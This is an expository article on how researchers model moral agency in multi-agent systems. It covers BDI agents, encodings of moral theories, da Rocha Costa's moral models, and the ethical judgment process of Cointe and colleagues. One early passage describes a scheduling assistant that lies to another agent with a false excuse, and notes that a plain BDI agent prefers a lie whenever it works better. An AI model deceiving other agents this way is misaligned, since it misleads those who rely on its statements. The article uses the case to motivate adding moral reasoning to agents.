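# Modelling moral agency and moral reasoning in multi-agent societies

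## Agents, moral theories and what a computational model needs

Artificial intelligence researchers model moral agency in multi-agent societies by writing programs that hold moral norms, judge one another's behaviour by those norms, and act partly on those judgements. They draw on research into multi-agent systems, in which many programs or robots share an environment, and on machine ethics, the study of how a machine could apply moral principles for itself. They also borrow heavily from moral philosophy, though a philosophical theory usually needs much more detail before a program can apply it.

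### Agents and agent societies

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) lists this among the best-known definitions and distinguishes two kinds of artificial agent. A reactive agent answers each perceived event with a preset behaviour. A cognitive agent reasons over a model of the world and remembers past states. Moral judgment needs a cognitive agent, since a program without memory cannot judge anyone for what they did earlier.

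The most widely studied design for a cognitive agent is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. Beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures here, and the survey *BDI Agent Architectures* defines beliefs as the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself, desires as states of affairs to achieve, and intentions as commitments to achieving particular goals. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs and a set of plan-rules that specify when each plan can be used. An interpreter then runs a loop, which McNeill (2013) sets out in six steps in *Multi-agent Semantic Web Systems*: take in the next percept, revise the beliefs, compute the desires now open, weigh them and form intentions, work out a plan, and execute it. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*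 use "deliberation" for choosing which state to bring about and "means-ends reasoning" for working out how to do so.

*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes three software assistants, A, B and C, that keep their users' diaries. C proposes a meeting in time slot X. A perceives the proposal and revises its beliefs to include a clash between X and a planned gym visit. Suppose that A has two desires, to keep the gym visit and to have C accept the refusal without argument. It forms the intention to decline and looks for a plan. It could mention the gym, give no reason, or claim that there is a class at that time. In the published case A claims the class, which is a lie. Nothing in the six steps counts against lying, so a plain BDI agent will choose a false excuse over a true one if the false one works slightly better.

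According to Boissier and colleagues, Helder Coelho and Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa argued in 2009 that the ordinary cycle of observing, thinking, deciding and acting cannot deal with morality, because moral choice involves different kinds of goals, with preferences and priorities among them. They proposed extra layers for moral judgment and emotion. The argument holds for the cycle alone, but BDI agents can still serve as a base. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) keeps beliefs and desires and adds moral rules and ethical principles, without representing emotion.

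Several such agents in one environment make up a multi-agent system. Da Rocha Costa's *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* defines an agent society as a multi-agent system that is also open, organised, persistent and situated. It is open because agents can enter and leave freely, and organised because its work depends on an arrangement of individual and collective conducts. A conduct is a behaviour that an agent or group performs alone, or its part in an interaction. The society is persistent because this arrangement outlasts the members who come and go, and situated because everything happens in a definite physical environment whose objects the agents can use. If A, B and C belong to an office system in which new assistants register every week while the procedure for calling a meeting stays the same, they form a small society. Openness matters most for what follows, because the designer of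 A does not know who will join next month and so cannot assume that the newcomer will share A's rules.

### What three families of moral theory ask of a program

In consequentialist ethics, the right choice is the one with the morally best consequences. Its versions differ over whose welfare counts. Egoism maximises the agent's own welfare, while utilitarianism maximises the sum of everybody's. A program that works this way must forecast the outcome of each available action and rank those outcomes. To assess its excuse, A would have to estimate what B and C lose when the meeting moves to another slot, although B may not have told anyone which slots it prefers. Ranking the outcomes is no easier than forecasting them. In their earlier roadmap, Boissier and colleagues cite the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's list of eleven propositions, each defining all or part of "best consequences".

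Deontological ethics judges conduct against obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Thou shalt not kill" forbids a kind of act, whatever its results or the character of the person who does it. To apply this theory, a program needs a set of rules and a test of whether a particular act falls under one of them. Cointe and colleagues give two readings of honesty that a programmer might encode. In the first, an honest agent avoids telling others anything incompatible with its own beliefs. The second also requires the agent to tell its beliefs to someone who believes something else, so that it does not lie by omission. A's story about the class is dishonest on both readings. If A had declined without giving a reason and let C assume a prior engagement at work, the verdict would depend on which reading the programmer had chosen.

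Virtue ethics concerns whether an agent acts and thinks according to values such as wisdom, bravery and justice. Its subject is character, and a single excuse about a gym visit is weak evidence of character. A program would need a record of an agent's conduct over time, in varied situations, and a method for inferring traits from it. Cointe and colleagues instead write a virtue approach as general rules attached to values, such as "being generous is good", and apply the rules to one action at a time. This is easy to compute, but it leaves out the pattern of conduct over time that reveals a trait.

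The families are harder to tell apart once someone writes the rules down. The same paper's example of a consequentialist rule is an article of the French code of medical ethics that requires physicians to refrain from any act likely to discredit the profession. This is a prohibition that also mentions a consequence, so a program needs both a rule on acts and a forecast of what the public will think to apply it.

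Moral theories also assume that the agent following them is human. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) asks moral philosophers how a given theory changes when an artificial agent takes the human's place, and leaves open whether an artificial entity can be a moral agent at all. Whether or not it can, the practical difference is large, because a person applying the rule "do not lie" draws on a lifetime of knowing what counts as a lie, while a program has only the test that somebody gave it.

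### The good and the right

If a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket, many people would say that stealing is bad but that the orphan did nothing unacceptable. Cointe and colleagues use this case to show that the two judgments are answers to different questions, and that a program should keep them separate.

A theory of the good consists of moral values, such as generosity, and moral rules that call an action good or bad in a given context. Under the rule "stealing is bad", a hungry orphan's theft is still bad. A theory of the right consists of principles for deciding which action is acceptable, given these moral judgements and the agent's desires and abilities. One principle might allow a forbidden act when the alternative is starvation. Under a stricter principle, "avoid whatever a moral rule forbids", the theft is unacceptable given the same inputs.

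Boissier and colleagues draw the same distinction in the roadmap, where calling a thing good means affirming that it has positive value and calling it right means affirming that it ought to be chosen. This definition of right is somewhat stronger than the orphan case needs, since the orphan may take the apple but does not have to. The difference matters for a program because several actions may be acceptable, and the agent can perform only one of them. A principle may also fail to favour either of two options. Cointe and colleagues call this a dilemma and suggest that an agent rank several principles by preference, so that a lower one can decide where a higher one cannot.

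The literature places the three families of moral theory on both sides of the split between the good and the right. The roadmap treats consequentialism as a theory of the right. Cointe and colleagues introduce all three families as approaches to ethical principles, which belong to the right, but later encode all three as moral rules, which belong to the good. It is therefore useful to check which part of a "deontological agent" the word "deontological" describes.

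The separation is most useful when agents disagree. Two agents that disagree about the orphan may differ on whether stealing is bad, or they may agree on that and differ on whether hunger excuses it. An agent that stores its rules and principles separately can find the source of the disagreement by applying its own principles to the other agent's rules, or the other agent's principles to its own rules.

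### Norms, laws and conventions

In da Rocha Costa's notation, a moral norm prohibits, requires or permits a class of conducts for a class of agents. Traffic laws and the rule of keeping right on a pavement have the same form, so the form does not show what makes a norm moral. Moral norms differ from these other norms in why agents comply and in what happens when they do not.

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) uses walking on the right as its standard example of a convention. It follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a population when it is common knowledge there that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The right-hand side has no value in itself, and nobody needs to punish people who walk on the left, because they bump into others and soon stop.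 By contrast, an institution enforces a law with explicit penalties such as fines, and the community itself enforces a moral norm, mostly by lowering the offender's standing.

On this account, moral norms are also more personal than laws or social norms because they follow from an agent's own values. An agent may hold a moral norm that nobody around it shares and still judge others by it. Mellema and colleagues mention Dutch cyclists who consider helmets needlessly cautious while abroad in a society that sees wearing them as part of behaving responsibly.

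A programming problem in the same paper illustrates the contrast. If every simulated pedestrian prefers the right-hand side, the crowd will look as if it follows a convention. But if all but one then switch to the left, the remaining pedestrian keeps right and collides with the rest, because its preference never depended on theirs. This behaviour is wrong for a model of a convention but roughly correct for a model of a moral norm, since an agent that believes lying is wrong should not start lying when surrounded by liars.

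The categories can overlap. Mellema and colleagues allow that several kinds of rule can govern one behaviour at once, and that a rule can change from one kind to another. For example, most Dutch women did not take paid work for a long time, and what had been merely usual came to count as morally better. Cointe and colleagues separate morals from law by the absence of written rules, officials and explicit penalties, yet two of their examples come from written professional codes. A designer most needs to decide whether agents can break the rule. A school can forbid parking at its gate, or it can put up a barrier. Mellema and colleagues call a norm regimented when it is enforced as the barrier does, by making violation impossible, so there are no violations for anyone to judge.

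### When other agents act and judge

Much of machine ethics has concerned a single agent facing one hard choice. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier observe that typical approaches assume one moral agent and a recipient of its action, and they expect cases in which several actors share responsibility to become more common. Cointe and colleagues reviewed existing designs in 2016, from rules fixed in advance for every foreseen situation to full cognitive architectures with explicit norms, and found that these often treated other agents as part of the environment. The imbalance persisted in 2023, when the handbook chapter *Computational Approaches to Morality* placed most computational work in moral decision making, less in moral judgment, and least in moral emotions, sanctions and communication.

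Later in the scheduling case, after A's lie, C proposes a different slot, Y, which does not suit B. Meanwhile, A has confided to B that there is no class, only the gym. B can accept Y against its own preferences, or it can betray A's confidence by telling C the truth and get the meeting moved back to X. B faces this choice only because A lied to C and then confided in B. A model of B alone could list and rank the two options, but it would leave out the fact that A had wronged C, which is surely relevant to how much A's privacy should weigh. In the version that Boissier and colleagues follow to its end, B tells C the truth.

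The agents may then judge B by different principles. C will approve of what B did if it puts honesty first, but A will not if it puts privacy first. Neither is wrong by its own standards. A single built-in moral theory would only hide this disagreement, and it would fail in an open society, whose members come from different designers. Boissier and colleagues therefore say that, besides making good choices itself, an ethical agent should be able to represent its own ethics and another agent's, judge the other agent by comparing the two, and take that judgment into account when it decides.

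Anyone building a working model of such a society has to settle four questions. The first is what the model records. C cannot assess the lie unless a record shows that A sent that message at that time, and the record must also state, or let C work out, that the message was false. The second is how an agent judges what is on record. C may apply its own rules or A's, and it may know little about why A acted. The third is who is to blame, and how much. The meeting moved because A lied, but B knew the truth for a while, and either of them could have spared C some trouble. The fourth is what changes as a result. C might refuse A's next excuse, warn a newcomer, or do nothing. If C stores a low opinion of A but none of its plan-rules uses that opinion, C will behave as if it had never judged A.

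## Morality as part of the society: norms, moral facts and recorded judgments

In 2016 da Rocha Costa proposed a format for the records, norms and verdicts that C would need to hold A's lie against A. His moral system consists of the norms and values about the conducts possible in a society, and any available knowledge about those conducts, norms and values. He defines the data structures in which a society could keep a list of right and wrong acts, and the rules for adding to them, but does not provide the list himself.

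### Four kinds of moral proposition

Da Rocha Costa writes moral norms as `prohib(Ag, Cnd)`, `oblig(Ag, Cnd)` or `permit(Ag, Cnd)`, where Ag is the class of agents and Cnd is the class of conducts. A moral fact has the form `prfrm_t(ag, cnd)`, which means that agent ag performs conduct cnd at time t. The time can be in the future, so an agent's future act also counts as a moral fact. A moral judgment has the form `asgn_t(ag, mfct, mv)`, which means that, at time t, agent ag assigns the moral value mv to the moral fact mfct. The only moral values are praise and blame, and neither comes in degrees.

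Moral judgment rules connect the other three kinds of proposition. There are two of them:

- If conduct cnd complies with norm mnrm, and an agent performs cnd at time t, then another agent may praise it for this at any time t′.
- If conduct cnd does not comply with norm mnrm, and an agent performs cnd at time t, then another agent may blame it for this at any time t′.

Both rules only grant permission. An agent that sees a violation may blame the offender or do nothing, and the rules give it no reason to prefer either.

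A group can replace an agent in any of these forms. For example, a night shift can jointly break a norm, and the day shift can jointly blame the night shift for it. Judging is also conduct, so agents can judge one another's judgments, and the model can represent a dispute over whether a reproach was fair.

### The moral model and its update

Da Rocha Costa collects these propositions in a structure with five parts, which he calls a moral model:

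- `RAgs`, the agents and groups that the model covers
- `MNrms`, the norms valid in the model
- `MJRls`, the judgment rules that those agents and groups have adopted
- `MFcts`, moral facts that involve them
- `MJdgms`, judgments that they have made

He requires `MJdgms` to be a subset of `MFcts`, so that agents can also judge judgments. A fact consists of an agent performing a conduct, but a judgment consists of an agent assigning a value, so a program that implements this needs a function that turns "A assigned blame" into "A performed an act of blaming".

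Each agent builds its own moral model and decides which agents to include in it; the society has no central model. Da Rocha Costa describes the core of one agent's model of another as the norms the first agent believes the second has adopted. But none of the model's five parts records which agent holds which norm, so an agent needs a separate model for each colleague to keep their norms distinct.

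When an agent judges another, it adds the verdict to `MJdgms` in its model. It also adds the judged agent to `RAgs` and the conduct to `MFcts` if they are not already there. The judgment rule must already be in `MJRls`, so the agent cannot make up a rule to fit the case. The definition covers only additions, so an agent that discovers it blamed another by mistake has no defined way to withdraw the blame.

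### A pallet in a warehouse

Suppose that A, B and C are now warehouse robots, and that a fourth robot, D, has reserved a pallet. All three hold both judgment rules, and each starts with a single norm:

- A holds `prohib(Staff, TakeReserved)`: staff may not take stock that another agent has reserved ("no taking").
- B holds `oblig(Staff, ShipUrgent)`: staff must ship urgent orders at once ("ship urgent").
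- C holds `prohib(Staff, BlameUnasked)`: staff may not blame a colleague without first asking for its reason ("ask first").

At 10:00 B takes D's pallet to fill an urgent order. A sees this, while C is in another aisle. At 10:05 A sends everyone a message blaming B, without having asked B anything. At 10:10 C sends everyone a message blaming A for blaming B.

Da Rocha Costa defines an update only for the agent that judges. The table below adds the assumption that a robot also records its own conduct, the conduct it sees and the judgments it receives by message.

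| Time | Robot | Agents covered | Norms | Judgment rules | Moral facts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | A | A | no taking | both | none | none |
| 9:59 | B | B | ship urgent | both | none | none |
| 9:59 | C | C | ask first | both | none | none |
| 10:00 | A | A, B | no taking | both | B takes pallet | none |
| 10:00 | B | B | ship urgent | both | B takes pallet | none |
| 10:00 | C | C | ask first | both | none | none |
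| 10:05 | A | A, B | no taking | both | B takes pallet; A blames B | A blames B |
| 10:05 | B | A, B | ship urgent | both | B takes pallet; A blames B | A blames B |
| 10:05 | C | A, C | ask first | both | A blames B | A blames B |
| 10:10 | A | A, B, C | no taking | both | B takes pallet; A blames B; C blames A | A blames B; C blames A |
| 10:10 | B | A, B, C | ship urgent | both | B takes pallet; A blames B; C blames A | A blames B; C blames A |
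| 10:10 | C | A, C | ask first | both | A blames B; C blames A | A blames B; C blames A |

B stores A's verdict at 10:05 without agreeing with it, because `MJdgms` only records who judged whom. By 10:10, A's and B's records match in every column except the norms. An agent can also judge its own conduct, so B could praise itself for the same act under "ship urgent".

C never records the taking. It can blame A for blaming B without having an opinion on whether B took anything, because it judges only A's conduct.

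C has also broken its own norm, since it did not ask A for a reason before blaming it. Under "ask first", C may therefore be blamed by itself or by any other robot that adopts the norm. Each new verdict is a moral fact that a robot can judge in turn, and the definitions do not limit how many times this can happen. B still has the pallet, because the model does not connect a stored verdict to what a robot does next.

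### Structure without content

Da Rocha Costa proposes to describe the structure and operation of a moral system but not the content of its norms, by analogy with Hans Kelsen's theory of legal systems. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen argues that a legal norm is valid because somebody with authority created it in the prescribed way. A criminal statute is valid because the legislature passed it, and the legislature gets its authority from the constitution. No earlier law authorizes the first constitution, so anyone who treats it as binding must presuppose a "basic norm" that one ought to behave as the constitution prescribes. On this view "any kind of content might be law", and a theorist can describe a legal system without asking whether its laws are good.

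By Kelsen's own account, morality fits this treatment less well. In *General Theory of Law and State* he distinguishes legal systems of this kind from systems whose norms are valid because of their content, and his examples of the latter are moral. "You must not lie" follows from a general norm of truthfulness, and "You must not hurt your neighbor" follows from the norm of loving one's neighbour. Leaving out the content of such a system also leaves out the reason its norms are binding. Da Rocha Costa adopts Kelsen's level of description but little of the theory behind it, and he offers no substitute for that reason. A norm is valid in A's model if it is in A's `MNrms`, and the model specifies neither a basic norm nor a procedure for admitting new norms.

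This may be an advantage for an open society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, critics have shown that even legal systems are almost never as unified, or as separate from one another, as Kelsen assumed. We have even less reason to expect a single source for all the norms in a warehouse with robots from three manufacturers.

Kelsen's account of sanctions carries over more easily. Kelsen writes that when people shun a murderer, nobody organises this moral reaction. Da Rocha Costa's judgment rules work the same way, since nobody appoints A to blame B, and C's blame of A is not an appeal to a higher court.

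### Knowledge that works like belief

Da Rocha Costa calls the contents of a moral model "moral knowledge" and builds on a definition of knowledge from computer science. Engineers often say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that its data packet has arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, make this way of talking precise. At any point a processor has a view, such as its history of messages sent and received. The processor knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every situation where the processor would have the same view. The actual situation is one of these, so whatever the processor knows is true. Halpern and Moses note that philosophers distinguish knowledge from belief mainly by this property.

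Da Rocha Costa applies the definition to a society by introducing an external observer, O, with access to every detail. O specifies the set of states the society could be in and a truth function that marks each basic proposition true or false in each state. In the warehouse, O might be a designer who has all the logs. Da Rocha Costa calls O's account objective but adds that it still depends on O's point of view.

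He then gives each agent its own truth function. An agent "relativistically" knows a proposition if its truth function makes the proposition true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Suppose that D cancelled its reservation at 9:55 and A missed the notice. Let p be the proposition that D has a reservation on the pallet at 10:00. O's truth function makes p false. A's truth function makes p true in every state that A cannot tell apart from the actual one, so A relativistically knows p. Those states include the actual one, so A counts p as true there too and cannot notice the error.

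The rule that only true things are known therefore holds under A's truth function but not under O's. In Halpern and Moses's system, which has one truth function for everybody, A could have failed to know that the reservation was gone, but it could not have "known" the opposite. Da Rocha Costa's "relativistic knowledge" can be false, as a belief can. A's blame of B thus rests on a belief about B that can be wrong even though A applied its norm and judgment rule correctly.

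A separate truth function for each agent also makes it hard to tell a mistake from a difference in meaning. A may take "reserved" to mean that the database lists a reservation, while B takes it to mean that the pallet carries a tag. If the database lists a reservation but the pallet has no tag, A and B will disagree about p even though neither is wrong about the warehouse. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, separate the two by giving each agent an interpretation, which settles what a statement means to it, and a probability measure, which represents what it believes about the state of the world. The difference matters for blame, because a copy of the cancellation notice would correct A's mistake but would not change what A means by "reserved".

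Halpern and Kets also prove that any formula satisfiable in a structure where agents interpret statements differently is satisfiable in one where they all interpret them the same way. If the language can state how each agent interprets a formula, one shared interpretation is enough. A programmer could apply this by storing "reserved in the database" and "reserved by tag" as two propositions, with one truth function for both. Halpern and Kets still think it is useful to model ambiguity directly.

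The definition raises two more practical difficulties. Da Rocha Costa lets A ascribe knowledge of a proposition to B only if A can verify that B knows it from O's point of view and A also relativistically knows it. But A is inside the warehouse and has no access to O's view. The rule also does not help A represent B's false beliefs, such as a sincere impression that nobody had reserved the pallet, which might be B's best excuse.

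The other difficulty is that O ascribes knowledge from outside. As Halpern and Moses point out, a processor can "know" a fact on this definition without being aware of it or computing anything. It also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A robot that knew its norms and the relevant facts would therefore already know whether any given conduct complied, but the actual program still has to work this out. The sets `MFcts` and `MJdgms` are a better guide for an implementation than the knowledge operator, because a robot can look things up in them.

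### What the robots share

If every agent has its own moral model, the morality of the warehouse as a whole is not obvious. In *The Tupinambá* (2023), which models an indigenous society of Brazil, da Rocha Costa places morality beside law and custom in a society's "ideological system". He defines a group's ideology as the intersection of its members' ideologies. By this definition, A, B and C have no shared morality, because no norm appears in all three models.

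Even if all three robots privately held the norm "no taking", it might not have much effect as a shared norm, because each robot might think it was the only one that held it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this problem with a puzzle about a group of children, some with mud on their foreheads, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. If two or more are muddy, all the children already know this, yet the muddy ones can eventually work out their own condition only after the announcement. Telling each child privately would not have helped. The public announcement creates common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

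The robots cannot easily create common knowledge as the father does. Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. If the warehouse network sometimes loses messages, A cannot make its blame of B common knowledge by messaging everyone, no matter how many acknowledgements are sent. Da Rocha Costa defines common knowledge, but develops his moral model only for what individual agents know.

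His later *Symbolic Environments of Agent Societies* instead represents a society's morality in a shared environment that its members can consult and change. Robots can look up one another's norms there, but a robot that has done so still cannot be sure that the others have.

### Two senses of "moral fact"

Moral philosophers usually use the term "moral fact" differently. A moral realist holds that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes about them. If taking the pallet was wrong, the realist would call its wrongness a moral fact. For da Rocha Costa, the moral fact is only that B took the pallet at 10:00. A security camera could record this, and a philosopher who denies that anything is objectively wrong could accept every entry in the table.

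A recorded judgment is not a moral fact in the realist's sense either. "A blames B" can be true when B has done nothing wrong. Compliance comes closer, since it depends on whether an act matches a norm, but the norm is part of somebody's model. Kelsen argues that a norm does not describe reality, so it can be valid or invalid but not true or false. On his account, one sense of calling conduct "bad" is that it departs from a norm the speaker presupposes to be valid.

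Da Rocha Costa's formalism leaves some doubt about whether norms themselves can be objectively true. He classes norms as propositions, and O's truth function assigns a value to every basic proposition. Taken literally, this would mean that O determines whether taking reserved stock is objectively prohibited, which is close to moral realism. His illustrations suggest a more modest reading, in which the proposition is that an agent knows a rule belongs to its own set. A programmer should prefer this reading, because they can verify such a proposition by inspecting the robot's memory but cannot determine from any log whether the prohibition itself is true.

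### Testing the judgment rules

Both judgment rules depend on whether conduct complies with a norm, a relation that da Rocha Costa says in a footnote he leaves formally undefined. It is the only link between norms and verdicts, so a programmer has to define it. One candidate is Kelsen's definition, under which conduct conforms to a norm when the individual behaves as the norm stipulates, and is at variance with it when the individual behaves in any other way. An obligation stipulates an act, while a prohibition stipulates that the agent refrain, so any act outside the forbidden class conforms to the prohibition.

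Suppose that B drives to its charging station at 10:20. This complies with "no taking" because B is not taking reserved stock, so A may praise B for it. A may also praise B for anything else it does that day except taking reserved stock. People tend to reserve praise for conduct that was difficult or went beyond duty, and do not usually praise one another just for not stealing. A moral model does not record whether an act was difficult or went beyond duty.

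Obligations cause the opposite problem. Driving to the charging station is not shipping an urgent order, so it does not comply with "ship urgent", and B may blame itself for recharging. Both problems arise because conduct must either comply with a norm or not. A third option, that the norm does not apply to the conduct, would allow neither praise nor blame. Permissions need this option too, because an agent with permission to rest does nothing wrong by working.

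The compliance relation also compares conduct with a norm without considering who acted. If "no taking" applied only to picking robots, and a supervisor robot moved the pallet, the act would still fail the test, and A could blame the supervisor. Kelsen notes that a norm is valid for certain people, at certain times and places, and for certain acts. A workable test would have to check each of these.

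A case in *Symbolic Environments of Agent Societies* shows that a moral judgment can depend on the class of agents a norm covers. Da Rocha Costa models the religious norms of a sugar plantation in colonial Brazil, where enslaved people identified African deities with Catholic saints. The enslaved people's framework permits followers of African cults to dance for saints, while the masters' framework prohibits Catholics from doing so. In an imagined simulation, an overseer finds enslaved people dancing before the image of a saint and must decide whether to punish them. As the model is coded, the dancers are followers of African cults, and nobody can be both a follower and a Catholic. The masters' prohibition therefore does not cover them, although a test that ignored the class of agents would count their dancing as a violation.

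The moral model lacks some of the information needed to test compliance. `MFcts` records that B took a pallet, but whether the pallet was reserved stock depends on D's reservation, which is not anybody's conduct and does not fit in any of the model's five parts. In *The Tupinambá*, da Rocha Costa writes conditions into the norms themselves, for example by prohibiting a family from cultivating a plot if the plot does not belong to it. The warehouse norm could take the same form, but the robot would still need a separate record of who has reserved what.

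Each judgment rule also considers only one norm at a time. An agent that held both "no taking" and "ship urgent" could blame B for taking the pallet and praise it for the same act. Da Rocha Costa defines a moral conflict as a case where one rule permits or obliges a conduct and another forbids it, but gives no method for resolving such conflicts. A ranking of principles, like the one Cointe and colleagues suggest for dilemmas, might decide the case, but the model has no place to store it. The rules also don't require the judgment to come after the act. Since a moral fact may be in the future and an agent may judge at any time, A could have blamed B at 9:50 for what B would do at 10:00.

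Neglected obligations are harder to handle. Suppose staff must scan every pallet they move, and B moves one without scanning it. The blame rule applies only to a conduct that somebody performed, and B performed no scan that could be recorded, so the neglect leaves no moral fact. Da Rocha Costa does not say whether an omission qualifies as a conduct, though Kelsen counts refraining from an act as behaviour that a norm can regulate.

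A programmer who treats omissions as conducts has to decide when they occur. If B has not scanned the pallet at 10:00, it may still do so at 10:01, so the obligation needs a deadline. The program must also limit which omissions it records, since B is failing to do countless things at any moment. Recording only missed deadlines would keep the list short. A may still record an omission wrongly, because its model may lack a scan that happened while A was not watching.

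C's judgment at 10:10 already relied on an omission. C blamed A for not asking B first, and its evidence was that it had received no such question. If A had asked B in person at 10:02, while C was in the other aisle, C would have blamed A wrongly.

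## Moral theories as steps in an agent's choice of action

A plain BDI agent compares plans only by how well they serve its desires. The ethical judgment process of Cointe and colleagues adds moral tests to that comparison, with separate steps for the theory of the good and the theory of the right. An agent can use the process to judge another agent's conduct as well as its own options.

### Four steps from a situation to an action

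| Step | Input | Knowledge it uses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | the state of the world | none specified | beliefs and desires |
| Evaluation | beliefs and desires | actions, with their conditions and consequences | desirable actions; feasible actions |
| Goodness | beliefs, desires and actions | value supports and moral rules | moral actions |
| Rightness | desirable, feasible and moral actions | ethical principles and a ranking of them | rightful actions |

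Suppose scheduling assistant A runs this process when C proposes slot X. In the awareness step, A forms the belief that X clashes with the gym visit and the desire to keep the visit. In the evaluation step, A compares each action's conditions with A's beliefs and each action's consequences with A's desires. Mentioning the gym, giving no reason and claiming a class are all feasible, and all are desirable because each would keep the gym visit.

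The goodness step uses value supports and moral rules. A value support links a moral value to an action in a situation. The one for honesty, `⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩`, means that telling agent α the statement φ supports honesty when the speaker believes φ. A moral rule attaches a valuation, such as "moral", "amoral" or "immoral", to an action or a value. For example, `⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩` makes killing a human immoral, and `⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩` makes honesty towards a liar quite good. The underscore marks a slot that the rule leaves open.

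If A has the rule that honesty is moral, mentioning the gym counts as moral. Claiming a class does not match the value support, so it is not moral, but it is not immoral either, because no rule condemns it. To make it immoral, the programmer has to add a rule against telling others what one disbelieves. Giving no reason also fails to match, even though a silent agent says nothing incompatible with its beliefs, so the formula is narrower than the definition of honesty it encodes.

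In the rightness step, an ethical principle is a function that takes an action and the agent's beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, and returns true or false. Once the programmer has added the missing rule, the principle "Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids" returns false for claiming a class and true for the other two options. The agent applies every principle to every action, then uses its ranking of the principles to choose. The comparison is lexicographic, meaning that an action that passes the top principle beats one that fails it, and if two actions tie, the agent compares them on the next principle.

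Some moral theories do not naturally give a true-or-false answer. Utilitarianism, for instance, ranks actions from best to worst. A programmer would have to choose a cut-off, perhaps returning true for only the best available action or for every action that does more good than harm. These are different moral positions, and an agent that used the second could choose an action that is not the best.

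### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a case that Benjamin Constant used against Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. A fugitive is hiding in a host's house. A murderer comes to the door, asks where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill the host unless he cooperates. The host has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and wants to avoid trouble with the murderer. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

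He knows three principles:

- P1: do an action if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it.
- P2: avoid an action if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- P3: satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Thomas Aquinas, permits an act that has a bad effect if four conditions hold. The act must be good or morally neutral. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

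| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | true | false | true |
| Lie | true | false | false |
| Refuse to answer | true | true | true |

The host ranks P3 first, then P2, then P1. Lying fails P3, while telling the truth and refusing both pass it. P2 breaks the tie, so he refuses. If he used only P3, he would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing.

He refuses whatever the order of the principles, because refusing satisfies all three. The order only affects how soon he reaches that answer. With P2 on top, refusing wins at once, but with P1 on top, all three actions tie and he needs the lower principles to separate them.

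Telling the truth also beats lying under every ranking, since it passes every principle that lying passes and P3 as well. If the murderer will treat silence as a confession, refusing is no longer a real option, and the host will reveal where the fugitive is however he ranks the principles. Most people who find Constant's example persuasive think he should lie. To make him do so, a programmer would need a principle that counts preventing a murder as more important than avoiding a lie, which none of the three does.

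Telling the truth is preferred to lying only because of P3, and the paper gives the true and false values but not the functions that compute them. Telling the truth passes only if someone has already decided that the host's reason is grave enough to justify exposing the fugitive to death. The doctrine requires this comparison but does not specify how much weight to give each side.

*Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) includes a second version of the case, without P3. The host has the rules "endangering others is immoral" and "lying is immoral", and he knows that he will die in the fugitive's place if he refuses to answer. Refusing endangers only himself, so it breaks neither rule and he again chooses it. But telling the truth and lying now have identical values under P1 and P2. If refusing were impossible, this host would face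 a dilemma, whereas the first host would have betrayed the fugitive.

### Robin Hood

The order of principles does matter in the program that Cointe and colleagues wrote to test the process. They used Answer Set Programming, in which a programmer writes facts and logical rules and a solver computes sets of conclusions that satisfy them. An agent called Robin Hood can give to, steal from, tax or court other agents, or wait. The program omits the awareness step, so the programmer enters Robin's beliefs directly, including that Paul is poor and Prince John is rich. Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich.

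Giving counts as generous, while stealing and taxing do not, and a moral rule makes it moral to be generous to the poor. The program classifies giving to Paul as moral and taxing him as immoral, but it does not classify stealing from Prince John as immoral.

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains Robin's six principles in plain language. The table lists them in Robin's order of preference, with the actions that pass each one.

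| Principle | Meaning | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| `perfAct` | possible, desired and moral, with no immoral consequences | none |
| `dutNR` | possible and moral but not desired, with no immoral consequences | give to Paul |
| `desNR` | possible and desired, with no immoral consequences | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
| `dutFst` | possible and moral, with no immoral consequences | give to Paul |
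| `nR` | possible and not undesirable, with no immoral consequences | all eleven actions listed |
| `desFst` | possible and not undesirable | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

No action passes `perfAct`, so Robin moves to `dutNR` and gives to Paul. Boissier and colleagues explain that Robin prefers a perfect act, then one that leaves no regrets about morals or desires, then one that only satisfies morals.

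If `desNR` came before `dutNR`, Robin would no longer give to Paul. Instead, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would tie for first place. These three actions have the same values under all six principles, so no tie-breaking rule based on the principles could separate them.

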